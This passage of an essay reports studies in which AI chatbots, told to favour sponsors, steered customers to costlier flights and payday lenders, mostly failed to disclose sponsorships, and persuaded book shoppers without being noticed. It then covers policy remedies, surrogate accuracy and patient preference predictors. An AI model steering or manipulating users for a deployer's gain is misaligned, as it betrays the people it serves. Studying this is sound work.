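*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI models do when the company that deploys them has a conflict of interest. Each model played an assistant on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions were to favor three sponsoring airlines, picked at random. One version read: "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners."

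A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model could suggest a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500, or a flight at a similar time on another airline costing $500 to $699. The instructions encouraged the model to favor the sponsors but didn't require it, so it could suggest the cheaper flight without disobeying. The researchers tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

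All but five of the models suggested the expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows five of the newer ones.

| | Suggested the sponsored flight | Failed to disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

The figures on disclosure come from a separate test, in which the customer had already asked to book the cheaper airline, and cover only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight anyway. Across all the models, 65% of these replies did not say that the airline was a sponsor, although nobody had told the models to hide the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves.

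The model that pushed the expensive flight least often was also the least likely to mention the sponsorship. So a model can serve the customer fairly well without reliably disclosing whom else it serves. A regulator who checked only for disclosure would have ranked these five models in almost the reverse order of how well they served the customer.

### Richer and poorer customers

The models suggested the expensive flight to richer customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Wealth may not explain the whole gap, because the richer customers, such as a neurosurgeon, were mostly flying for a holiday, a concert or a visit to friends, while the poorer ones, such as a fast-food worker, usually had an urgent problem at home.

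A follow-up experiment stated the customer's wealth and the site's commission outright. Wu and colleagues then modeled the probability of suggesting the sponsored flight as

*P* = σ(α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ)

where *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, *w* is the customer's wealth, *r* is the commission rate, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The baseline α captures how readily the model favors sponsors. The weight β measures how much it cares about the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and γ measures how much it cares about the site's commission. An extra $700 is 140% of the wealth of someone with $500, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000.

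Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated this experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). At a 10% commission, the model suggested the expensive flight to 10% of customers with $500 and 88% of customers with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

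A greedy human travel agent would presumably push harder for a 20% commission than for 1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly followed the instruction to favor sponsors, except when the customer obviously couldn't afford the sponsored option. So the company that writes the instructions weighs the gains against the penalties, and the software carries out the company's decision with more or less restraint.

Telling the models to act only in the customer's best interests did not reliably restrain them. When Wu and colleagues added this instruction but left the sponsorship request in place, many models suggested the expensive flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually suggested it more often, in some conditions more than 90% of the time. The researchers don't explain why.

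Another test involved a more harmful sponsor. A user with money trouble, such as someone a few hundred dollars short on rent, asked for advice. The model had instructions to promote two payday lenders, but only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a lender, while every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time.

### Do newer models do better?

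Maier and colleagues reran the flight test in May 2026 on ten models that anyone can download, including two released in February and April 2026. On average, the models suggested the sponsored flight 47% of the time. The two newest were among the worst, at 81% for Qwen3.5-9B and 73% for Qwen3.6-35B. All ten suggested it more often to richer customers. In the payday-loan test, the models named a lender or payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies.

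The 47% figure is imprecise because it depends on which AI model judged the replies. Another model, GPT-4o, read each reply and decided which flight it recommended. When the researchers had two other models judge the same replies, the rates were 65% and 71%. An early version of their software gave 4.7% because the judging model used up its word limit before it reached a verdict.

Neither experiment covers today's strongest models, and the older results don't show whether those models would treat customers better or worse. Larger or newer models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families, and slightly better in the GPT family. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families they treated customers worse. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a customer is about to overpay, but it may also be better at persuading the customer to buy.

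### Shoppers who didn't notice

The flight experiments had no real customers, so they couldn't show whether anyone would have followed the advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers randomly made one in five books "sponsored".

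Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some groups the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
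| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant scored the share of the books they identified as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 14.6% did when it was also trying to hide the persuasion.

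Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing it to persuade had a large effect. All five models followed that instruction about equally well, and they rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books and described the others flatly, with added warnings and caveats. The warnings and flat descriptions were more strongly associated with sponsored choices than the praise was. Shoppers can't easily notice this bias because a lukewarm description of a book looks like honest advice.

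It's less clear that the participants lost anything. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they weren't worse on average than the rest. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. After learning about the persuasion, a net 5% or so of them switched from the book to the dollar. The experiment shows that a company can steer people without their noticing, and a company that earns commission would have reason to steer them towards something expensive.

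These were capable adults choosing a kind of product they knew well. Someone choosing a pension or a cancer treatment would probably find it harder to spot the bias, and a mistake would do more harm.

### Disclosure

The easiest remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, already asks endorsers in advertising to disclose connections that could affect how much weight people give to an endorsement.

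Salvi and colleagues found that participants who saw "Sponsored" labels and an explicit warning still chose sponsored books 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference was not statistically significant. The study was designed to detect differences of about ten points, so labels may have a small benefit that it did not detect. Even with the labels and warning, participants chose sponsored books far more often than the 22.4% of the time they were chosen on the search page.

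*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for AI, explains that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike what they learn. An agent's user may never see the options the agent rejected. A represented party usually can't evaluate a disclosure or go elsewhere, so disclosure has to go to someone who can act on it, such as a judge. Even that isn't enough if the judge approves whatever the advocate discloses.

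Telling people about the alternatives may help them more than telling them about the conflict. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored suggestions fell from 47% to 1%. Some of this drop must be due to the instruction to pick the cheapest flight, which leaves the model little choice. The request also helps only people who know to make it and who want something as easy to compare as a flight. A person in financial distress who asks what to do about the rent won't request a table of lenders.

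### Bans

A ban removes the conflict instead of warning people about it. Like Wisconsin's rule against relatives serving as guardians ad litem, Judge Romero's order to Friend is relatively easy to enforce because it depends only on who is married to whom.

The simplest ban for AI would be on advertising. Senator Edward Markey has introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of how AI companies combine advertising and subscriptions. Children are a sensible place to start because they are the users least able to recognize a sales pitch or judge what they are buying.

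Extending the ban to adults would cost more. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and Maier and colleagues cite reports that within six weeks these were bringing in revenue at a rate of roughly $100 million a year. Advertising can pay for capable assistants that people use for free, so without it some users would have to pay or accept a worse product. But someone who avoids a $10 monthly fee and overpays by $25 on one purchase a month is $15 a month worse off.

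A ban on advertising would also fail to prevent self-dealing. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy things for users from other websites. Amazon has a reason to steer users towards its own store even if no advertiser pays it. The European Union's Digital Markets Act prohibits certain large platforms from favoring their own products, which comes closer to addressing this problem.

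### A duty of loyalty

Every fiduciary owes a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the benefit of the beneficiary and not for themselves or anyone else. The duty covers conflicts that nobody thought to ban in advance, so it is useful for work as varied as a lawyer's or an AI agent's.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose this duty on the developers and deployers of AI agents that act for consumers. They propose four main obligations:

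- Disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- Use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

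The restriction on data covers even uses that do no harm to the client or user. A lawyer who trades stocks on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Similarly, a company would breach the duty if it studied its users' purchases to learn about its competitors, even if every user got a good price.

The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority a user has delegated to it, and only within the delegated task. Under the brief's proposal, it would first cover sectors such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. Rosa's savings agent would probably be covered early. The travel agent that books an overpriced partner hotel, one of the brief's own examples, might not be covered until later.

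The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would prohibit AI agents from benefiting their provider "to the detriment of the user". Providers would also register with the FTC, which would keep a list of trusted providers that meet basic privacy and security standards. The bill was still a discussion draft in August 2026, and its prospects in the Senate were uncertain.

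### Objections to the duty

Genasci Smith and colleagues agree with the objection that a bot is a tool that can't owe anyone a duty or pay damages, so they place the duty on the companies. They concede that courts are unlikely to impose that duty on their own, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly. Congress or a regulator would have to create it.

If a booking site tells a model to favor sponsors, the site seems responsible, and Wu and colleagues argue that both the website and the model's developer should answer for the chatbot. But a site that told GPT-5.1 to serve only the customer, and forgot to delete an old line about sponsors, could have ended up with an even more disloyal assistant. The site could hardly have predicted this, but the developer could have tested for it. The brief places the duty on both, which gives each a reason to check.

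Critics can also object that loyalty is too vague for a company to build into a product. They can ask how much an agent has to cost the user before it "materially" undermines the user's interests. The shopping agent's extra $25 was about 6% of the best price, and the readers who kept their sponsored books might say that nobody had undermined their interests. A company that has to act in users' best interests may also not know whether it can still recommend a vape.

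The duty is clearer if it covers only the company's own conflicts, because a company can stop taking secret commissions without first deciding what makes a life good. One practical test would be whether the agent would have given the same advice without the commercial relationship. A company can check this by running the same thousand flight requests with and without the line about sponsors and counting the differences. Nobody can rerun a guardian's decision in the same way to remove the influence of her husband's company.

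Cost is a more serious objection. Companies would have to test their agents, keep records and give up some revenue, and small companies would find this hardest. Requests for consent also slow an agent down. The brief limits both burdens by restricting the duty to delegated tasks and the consent rule to high-stakes actions. Whether the benefit justifies the remaining burden depends on how much money users now lose to conflicts they can't see, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

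Guardians already owe a duty of loyalty, but the guardians in GAO's report stole anyway. A new duty for AI companies would likewise do little if nobody could detect a breach. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users would rarely detect one, and that each user would usually lose too little to justify suing. They therefore want companies to report to the FTC when an agent causes financial damage or seriously departs from its instructions.

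A company may not want to report itself, and an agent that books a sponsor's flight because its instructions favor sponsors hasn't departed from those instructions. California's bureau shows how poorly self-reporting can work. The FTC would have a better chance of catching disloyal companies if it could demand an agent's instructions and run the test itself.

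## How well an advocate can know what another wants

An advocate with no conflict of interest can still be wrong about what the person they represent wants. Ruby's lawyer might honestly believe that she would choose her aunt if she understood her options, and nobody could check. Families face the same problem when a relative is unconscious, and medical researchers have found a way to measure how often the families guess right.

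### Asking patients and relatives separately

A surrogate is a person, often a relative, who makes medical decisions for a patient who has lost the capacity to decide. Most American states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate and expect the surrogate to use substituted judgment.

Researchers can't test surrogates on real decisions, because the patient can't say what they want. Instead, researchers recruit patients who can still decide and ask what they would want in a situation where they couldn't. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking up. The patient says whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer, and the researchers count how often the two match.

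*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 of these studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found that surrogates' median accuracy was 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. It is less discouraging about conversation, citing a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which earlier discussions mainly made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. If their accuracy doesn't improve as well, this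 does more harm than good, because a surrogate who says "I don't know" at least prompts a doctor to look for other evidence.

### What 68% is worth

Suppose 100 surrogates each predict whether their patient would want antibiotics, and 68 get it right. If the patients are evenly split, a stranger would get about 50 right by guessing, so the surrogates know something useful. If 80 of the patients want antibiotics, a stranger who always answers "yes" would get 80 right, 12 more than the surrogates.

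*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013), a stroke study with the same main title as the 2006 review, shows this happening. The researchers interviewed 200 pairs in a Michigan emergency department. None of the patients was there for a stroke, so the researchers asked each person to imagine one and choose between the standard clot-dissolving drug and an alternative.

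| Alternative to the drug | Patient and surrogate agreed | Always guessing the patients' more common choice | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| A standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| A trial that adapts to early results | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

In all four scenarios, always guessing the more common choice beats the surrogates. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

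κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the alternative was no treatment, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug. If surrogates had been paired with patients at random, they would still have agreed 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The real pairs agreed 96% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18.

Bryant and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading when nearly everyone makes the same choice, and they prefer a different statistic, which was 0.96 for this scenario. They have a point, since a doctor who followed these surrogates would rarely have given an unwanted treatment. But the doctor didn't need to ask a relative to know that most people want the drug. Consulting a relative could have made a difference only for the five of the 200 patients who refused it, and only one of those five had a surrogate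 who made the same choice.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the surrogates. They heard the questions in the same words as the patients and then rated how sure they were that the patient had made the same choice, so some may have given their own preference instead of predicting the patient's. The stranger also benefits from hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand that 58% of patients would join the adaptive trial. Still, the surrogates' average certainty for that trial was 7.5 out of 10, although their predictions were about as accurate as a coin flip.

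Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, avoided the hindsight problem by writing a rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse. In scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

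These scenarios were probably easier than average, since the surrogates beat their usual 68%. Many of the scenarios also described the patient's chances in words such as "unlikely", so the researchers had to decide how the rule applied. Still, the rule used no information about any individual patient, and the surrogates, who knew the patients personally, were not measurably more accurate.

### Relatives who predict themselves

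Surrogates may err partly because they project their own wishes onto the patient. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they would themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that surrogates believe they should respect their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside.

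Projection can be reasonable, because couples often want the same things. If a husband and wife would make the same choice 75% of the time, a husband who reports what he would want will be right 75% of the time. He might do worse if he tried harder to imagine her point of view. But he will be wrong every time they differ, which is when she most needs someone to speak for her. A GAL who has known a child for three weeks has much less reason than a husband to assume that they want the same things.

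Some errors also lean towards caution. In the stroke study, 52 pairs disagreed about joining the standard trial, and in 34 of these the patient wanted to join but the surrogate refused. *A mixed methods investigation* suggests that surrogates and patients may have different attitudes to risk. If so, a surrogate could know exactly what the patient values and still turn down a risk the patient would have taken.

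### Predicting choices with software

A patient preference predictor is software that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. Researchers have proposed three designs that each use different evidence about the patient.

A population predictor uses surveys of other people to predict what a patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease, who develops pneumonia. His doctor enters these facts into a computer, which might report that 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics. But the more closely the software matches him, the fewer people it has data on, and a survey of several thousand may include nobody like him.

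In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalized predictor they call the P4. They would further train a large language model on one patient's emails, medical records, interviews and perhaps social media posts. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what that patient would have wanted.

The remaining design presents people with medical dilemmas while they are still well. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes such a project in Singapore, which learns from a person's responses to scenarios how they weigh a longer life against comfort, independence and being a burden on others. In its simplest form, a predictor like this could score each treatment as

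*U* = *w*₁ × length of life + *w*₂ × comfort + *w*₃ × independence − *w*₄ × burden on others

and adjust the weights until the highest-scoring treatment was usually the one the person chose. This requires the person's time, but it asks about the kind of decision that the software will later have to predict.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the software learns from the answers. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4, now several generations old, and found an average accuracy of about 70%. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five of a patient's earlier choices to 64% with ten, then stopped improving. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a worse result for language models on a moral question, which patient should receive a donated kidney. Including 20 of a person's decisions in the prompt barely helped the models predict that person's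 other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, so the decisions contained plenty of information that the language models mostly failed to use.

### A Swiss prototype

Critics of the P4 built one of the first working predictors. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models that predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models were trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. The simplest used demographic facts such as age, another used information likely to be in hospital records, and the most personal added details about the individual's preferences.

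All three models predicted whether participants would want resuscitation better than the participants' own partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. The comparison with partners is more informative than the 70.6%, because the partners faced the same question about the same people. If 55% of participants wanted resuscitation, 70.6% is a considerable improvement on always guessing "yes", but if 70% did, the models learned almost nothing about individuals. The test also covered only one decision, and a model that predicts views on resuscitation well may be poor at predicting whether someone would accept a feeding tube.

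### Is a personalized predictor worth building?

Earp and colleagues answer many critics. Some say that language models are too unreliable for medicine and change their answers when someone rewords the question. Others worry that a model trained on Facebook posts would predict the preferences of the person someone pretends to be online. Starke and Jox, who later built the Swiss predictor, pointed out that a P4 might fall back on the most common view in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite view.

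Earp and colleagues accept many of these problems, but argue that critics should compare the P4 with what patients have now. A doctor's wording also affects how relatives answer, and people try to look good when they fill in an advance directive, a document that records their wishes for future care. Despite decades of campaigns, too few people write one. Some patients have no relatives, so even a mediocre predictor might serve them better than nothing. For patients with relatives, Earp and colleagues want the P4 to advise the family and doctors, who would still make the decision.

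They also cite a study in which a language model interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and then answered a social survey on their behalf. They suggest that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's 85% was measured relative to how consistently each person answered when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, then 85% of that would be 68%, the same as the surrogates' average. The 85% therefore can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%, though this doesn't show that the software is only as good as a relative, because the two figures come from different kinds of questions.

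People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any predictor can be. If a patient answers the same question differently two weeks later, the software has no single correct answer to predict.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that P4s would be flawed even if they were more accurate. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be completely paralyzed if she survives. Suppose Alice messaged a close friend a month ago that she couldn't imagine anything worse than being paralyzed and on a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the message itself, which also shows when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 will still produce an answer, which must come from patterns in other people's writing but may look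 as if it came from hers.

In the most realistic case, Alice contradicted herself. For years she belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralyzed people was a sin, and she repeated this to her family and on social media. Recently she confided to a friend that she was no longer sure, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A model trained on everything she wrote would probably favor the view that appears most often. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that finds relevant statements on both sides and shows them word for word, with the date and a link to the source.

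Marchegiani's argument is strongest when the person has left a clear statement. But a person's writing may contain hundreds of weak hints and no decisive one. Alice might have complained whenever she had to depend on others, turned down a well-paid job for one with more freedom, and visited a paralyzed uncle without ever saying what she thought of his life. A search for "life support" would miss all of this, but a good predictor might combine the hints. Marchegiani could reply that such a prediction relies on how other people with those traits choose and doesn't reflect anything Alice decided. That is partly true, but Alice's sister would reason in much the same way.

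The search tool also leaves the relatives to interpret what it finds. A sister who is projecting her own wishes can read ten quotations and give the most weight to the four she agrees with. Searching can reduce Alice's privacy too, because the tool might show her family a message about an affair, which a P4 would be less likely to reveal.

The two approaches could be combined, with a predictor giving a probability and the search tool showing the evidence, so that the family could see when a prediction rested on very little. For now, I expect the search tool to be safer, because a missed message leaves the family no worse informed than before, while a confident guess in Alice's own style might mislead them.

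### A correct prediction is not a decision

The philosopher Annoni, whose objection Marchegiani reports, argues that relying on even a perfect predictor wouldn't respect a patient's autonomy, because the preferences must be "directly expressed by the patient through some specific act of self-determination". Similarly, if a neighbor fills in Walter's ballot for the candidate Walter would have chosen, Walter still hasn't voted.

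Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 would draw on the patient's own words, and so would stay connected to the values the patient held. This makes the prediction a better guide to those values, but it is still not the patient's decision. However, Annoni's objection applies equally to a wife who correctly guesses what her husband would want, and few people conclude that doctors should ignore her.

A wife may have one advantage over software, because the patient may have appointed her. Choosing who will decide is itself an act of self-determination, even if the person chosen guesses poorly. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could use an advance directive to choose between a surrogate and a predictor. Someone who wrote "follow the software unless my wife objects" would have made a real decision about how others should decide for them. A hospital that ran the software on an unconscious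 stranger couldn't claim to be following such a decision.

Families also care about more than accuracy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they wouldn't use one, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than by substituted judgment.

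Another question is what the software should predict. Earp and colleagues describe a patient whose fear of needles would have made them refuse an intravenous drug, even though the drug would have served everything else they cared about. They want the P4 to predict what fits the patient's deeper values, not the refusal. That seems humane, but it makes the predictor harder to test. Researchers can check a predicted refusal against what the patient says, but to check a prediction about deeper values, someone must first decide which values those are.

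### When there are no wishes to find

All these studies define accuracy as the share of predictions that match the person's own choice. For some represented parties, no such choice exists, and more data or a better model won't supply one.

At three months old, Ruby has no view yet about where she should live. An advocate can't work out which placement is better by predicting what she will think at 20, because her opinion will depend partly on where she grows up. If she grows up happily with either her aunt or the foster family, she will probably be glad that the court chose that home. A prediction that she will favor either one could therefore come true because the judge acted on it.

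Animals have preferences, and an advocate can be right or wrong about some of them. A researcher could offer a macaque two enclosures and see which it enters. No such test could show whether Naruto wanted to sue a photographer, because wanting to sue requires concepts that a macaque doesn't have.

A river has no wants, so someone who tells a court that it wants to flow freely is describing what they value about it, or what nearby people and animals need from it. Those may be excellent reasons to remove a dam, but the judge can't treat them as instructions from the river.

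Some wishes of people not yet born are easy to guess. They will presumably want clean water, just as the future claimants in the Imerys bankruptcy will want money for treatment if they get cancer. But those claimants are already alive, whereas a decision about climate or population policy can change who is born. Future people's tastes will also depend on the world they inherit, so an advocate who predicts that they won't miss a forest may be right only because they grew up without it.

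An advocate for any of these parties has to argue for best interests, and part of that argument can still be tested. Ruby's GAL estimated a 15% chance of further abuse if she lived with her aunt. One case can't show whether this was a good estimate, but a hundred cases can. A common measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If abuse occurs in 15 of 100 similar placements, a GAL who always forecast 15% averages 0.128, and one who always forecast 40% averages 0.190.

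The Brier score covers only the placements that judges ordered, and nobody finds out what would have happened to the same child in the other home. It also doesn't test value judgments. A GAL might give Ruby's aunt six extra points for being family, but those points aren't a forecast, so no later event can prove them wrong.

A court can at least ask the advocate to state their values and let others challenge them. It can also give ten advocates the same file. If five recommend placing the child with the aunt and five with the foster family, the outcome depends heavily on who is appointed. If all ten agree, the recommendation is more consistent but not necessarily better, because advocates with similar backgrounds may share a blind spot. This is a particular problem for AI systems, because a court could consult a thousand copies of one system and get the same opinion from each.

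### AI voices for people who aren't in the room

Groups that have wishes may still be missing when others make decisions that affect them. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried using AI to speak for absent groups at a three-day assembly of 19 students who were advising their university on sustainability. The students had volunteered because they already cared about the subject, and the university's staff and neighbors weren't there.

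For half an hour, small groups of students drafted questions for a panel of experts while software transcribed the discussion. GPT-4o then invented three characters to represent people the students had overlooked, each with a job, an income, political views and a life story. The students picked one and read what that character disagreed with and thought was missing. One character, Tony, owned a small business and worried about the cost of the university's plans.

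The students found the tool useful, and several groups took up concerns it raised. One group's question to the experts, about affordable measures and the effect on small businesses, closely followed one the AI had suggested. Most of the AI's questions didn't reach the panel, partly because the students found them too general or had already thought of them. After the session, students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had also been talking to one another all day, and there was no control group.

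Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they didn't ask any real business owners whether Tony, the AI's invented neighbor, spoke for them. The experiment therefore shows that an invented character can remind students of their neighbors, but not that the AI knew what those neighbors wanted. One student worried that organizers might use such characters instead of inviting the people themselves.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) criticizes this use of AI directly. The paper draws on 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents and one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents filled in the survey that the human members had answered. In two-thirds of the runs, they then discussed the topic and filled in the survey again.

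| | Human assemblies | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Average distance between members' views at the start | 18.8 | about 6.5 |
| Change in that distance after discussion | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |
| Gain in consistency of reasoning | 0.099 | 0.029 |

The AI agents were polite and gave reasons, so their discussions scored about as well as those of a separate group of human participants. But their opinions were only about a third as far apart as the assembly members'. The last row uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share concerns also favor the same policies. For each pair of members, it takes the gap between how similar their concerns are and how similar their policy rankings are. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap. The AI groups improved by less than a third as much as the humans, and they got worse on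 some ethical disputes, such as how a Swedish city should treat begging.

Some of this similarity comes from the design, since most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions. Groups that mixed models from different companies started further apart, at about 9.5, but still at only half the human figure.

In a smaller test of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave each agent a set of values drawn from real assembly members' answers. The distance between the agents jumped to 27.7, well above the human level, so the instructions seem to have exaggerated the differences between members. The discussions didn't make the agents' reasoning more consistent. Human members had mostly moved closer on which policies they preferred, whereas the agents moved closer on which concerns mattered and stayed about as far apart on policies as before.

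These results conflict with what happened with the students less than they seem to, because Flechtner studied AI agents talking to one another, whereas Tony's job was to give humans something to discuss. Flechtner also accepts AI as a tool that supports human reasoning. The results count against letting Tony vote, or recording that the assembly had consulted local businesses. A university that wants to know what business owners think can use the AI to notice that none are present, and then invite some.

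### Race and class

A GAL who shares a child's background may guess the child's wishes better than one who doesn't, and the projection studies suggest why. But those studies involved couples, and there is very little direct evidence of racial or class bias in the judgments of GALs and CASA volunteers. Critics such as the Center for the Rights of Abused Children argue mainly from how much discretion a GAL has. That discretion could let bias affect a recommendation, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens or whom it hurts.

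An experiment could provide much better evidence. Researchers could give several hundred volunteers the same file on Ruby's aunt, describe her as Black in half the copies and white in the rest, and compare the recommendations. Class would be harder to test, because a low income can affect a child's welfare. The file would have to make clear that the aunt could feed Ruby and heat the apartment, so that any remaining difference in the recommendations reflected the volunteers' view of poor people.

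Court records are a weaker test of bias because judges don't assign volunteers at random. A difference in how often children with volunteers are adopted, for example, may come from the cases rather than the volunteers' judgment. Present evidence is not enough to say with confidence whether guardians ad litem are biased by race or class.

Predictors can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it, and some surrogates in the interview study worried that predictors would be biased against minorities. Suppose 80% of the majority but only 40% of a minority would refuse a treatment, and the minority makes up a tenth of all patients. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone is right 76% of the time overall, which sounds better than a typical surrogate. But it is wrong for 60% of minority patients, and a hospital would discover this only by measuring the rule's accuracy for them separately.

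## How to tell whether an advocate is any good

Researchers can check a relative's guess about what a patient wants by asking the patient, but Ruby can't provide that kind of check on her GAL. At six, she may like a GAL who brings crayons, but she can't tell whether the GAL called her school or read her medical records.

Evaluators therefore look instead at what happened to the child, count what the advocate did, or ask other people for their opinions.

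Outcomes such as adoption or a return home matter a great deal to children, and state databases already record them, but they also depend on the parents, the agency and the judge. A study of outcomes would have counted Paige and Kaitlin's case against their GAL, even though the judge overruled him.

Advocates have more control over how often they visit, call people and file motions, and evaluators can easily count these. But a GAL can visit a child five times without learning anything useful, and a GAL who knows that evaluators are counting visits has a reason to make many short ones.

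Judges see the work of many GALs, so their opinions are useful. However, a judge reading a GAL's report may not know that the GAL skipped a visit, and may think well of a GAL mainly because the hearings finish on time. A social worker may prefer a GAL who rarely challenges the agency.

### What 37 studies found

In 2021 OPPAGA reviewed 37 studies for the Florida legislature, which wanted to know whether lawyers or volunteers are better advocates for abused and neglected children. The results were too mixed, and many of the studies too weak, to settle the question.

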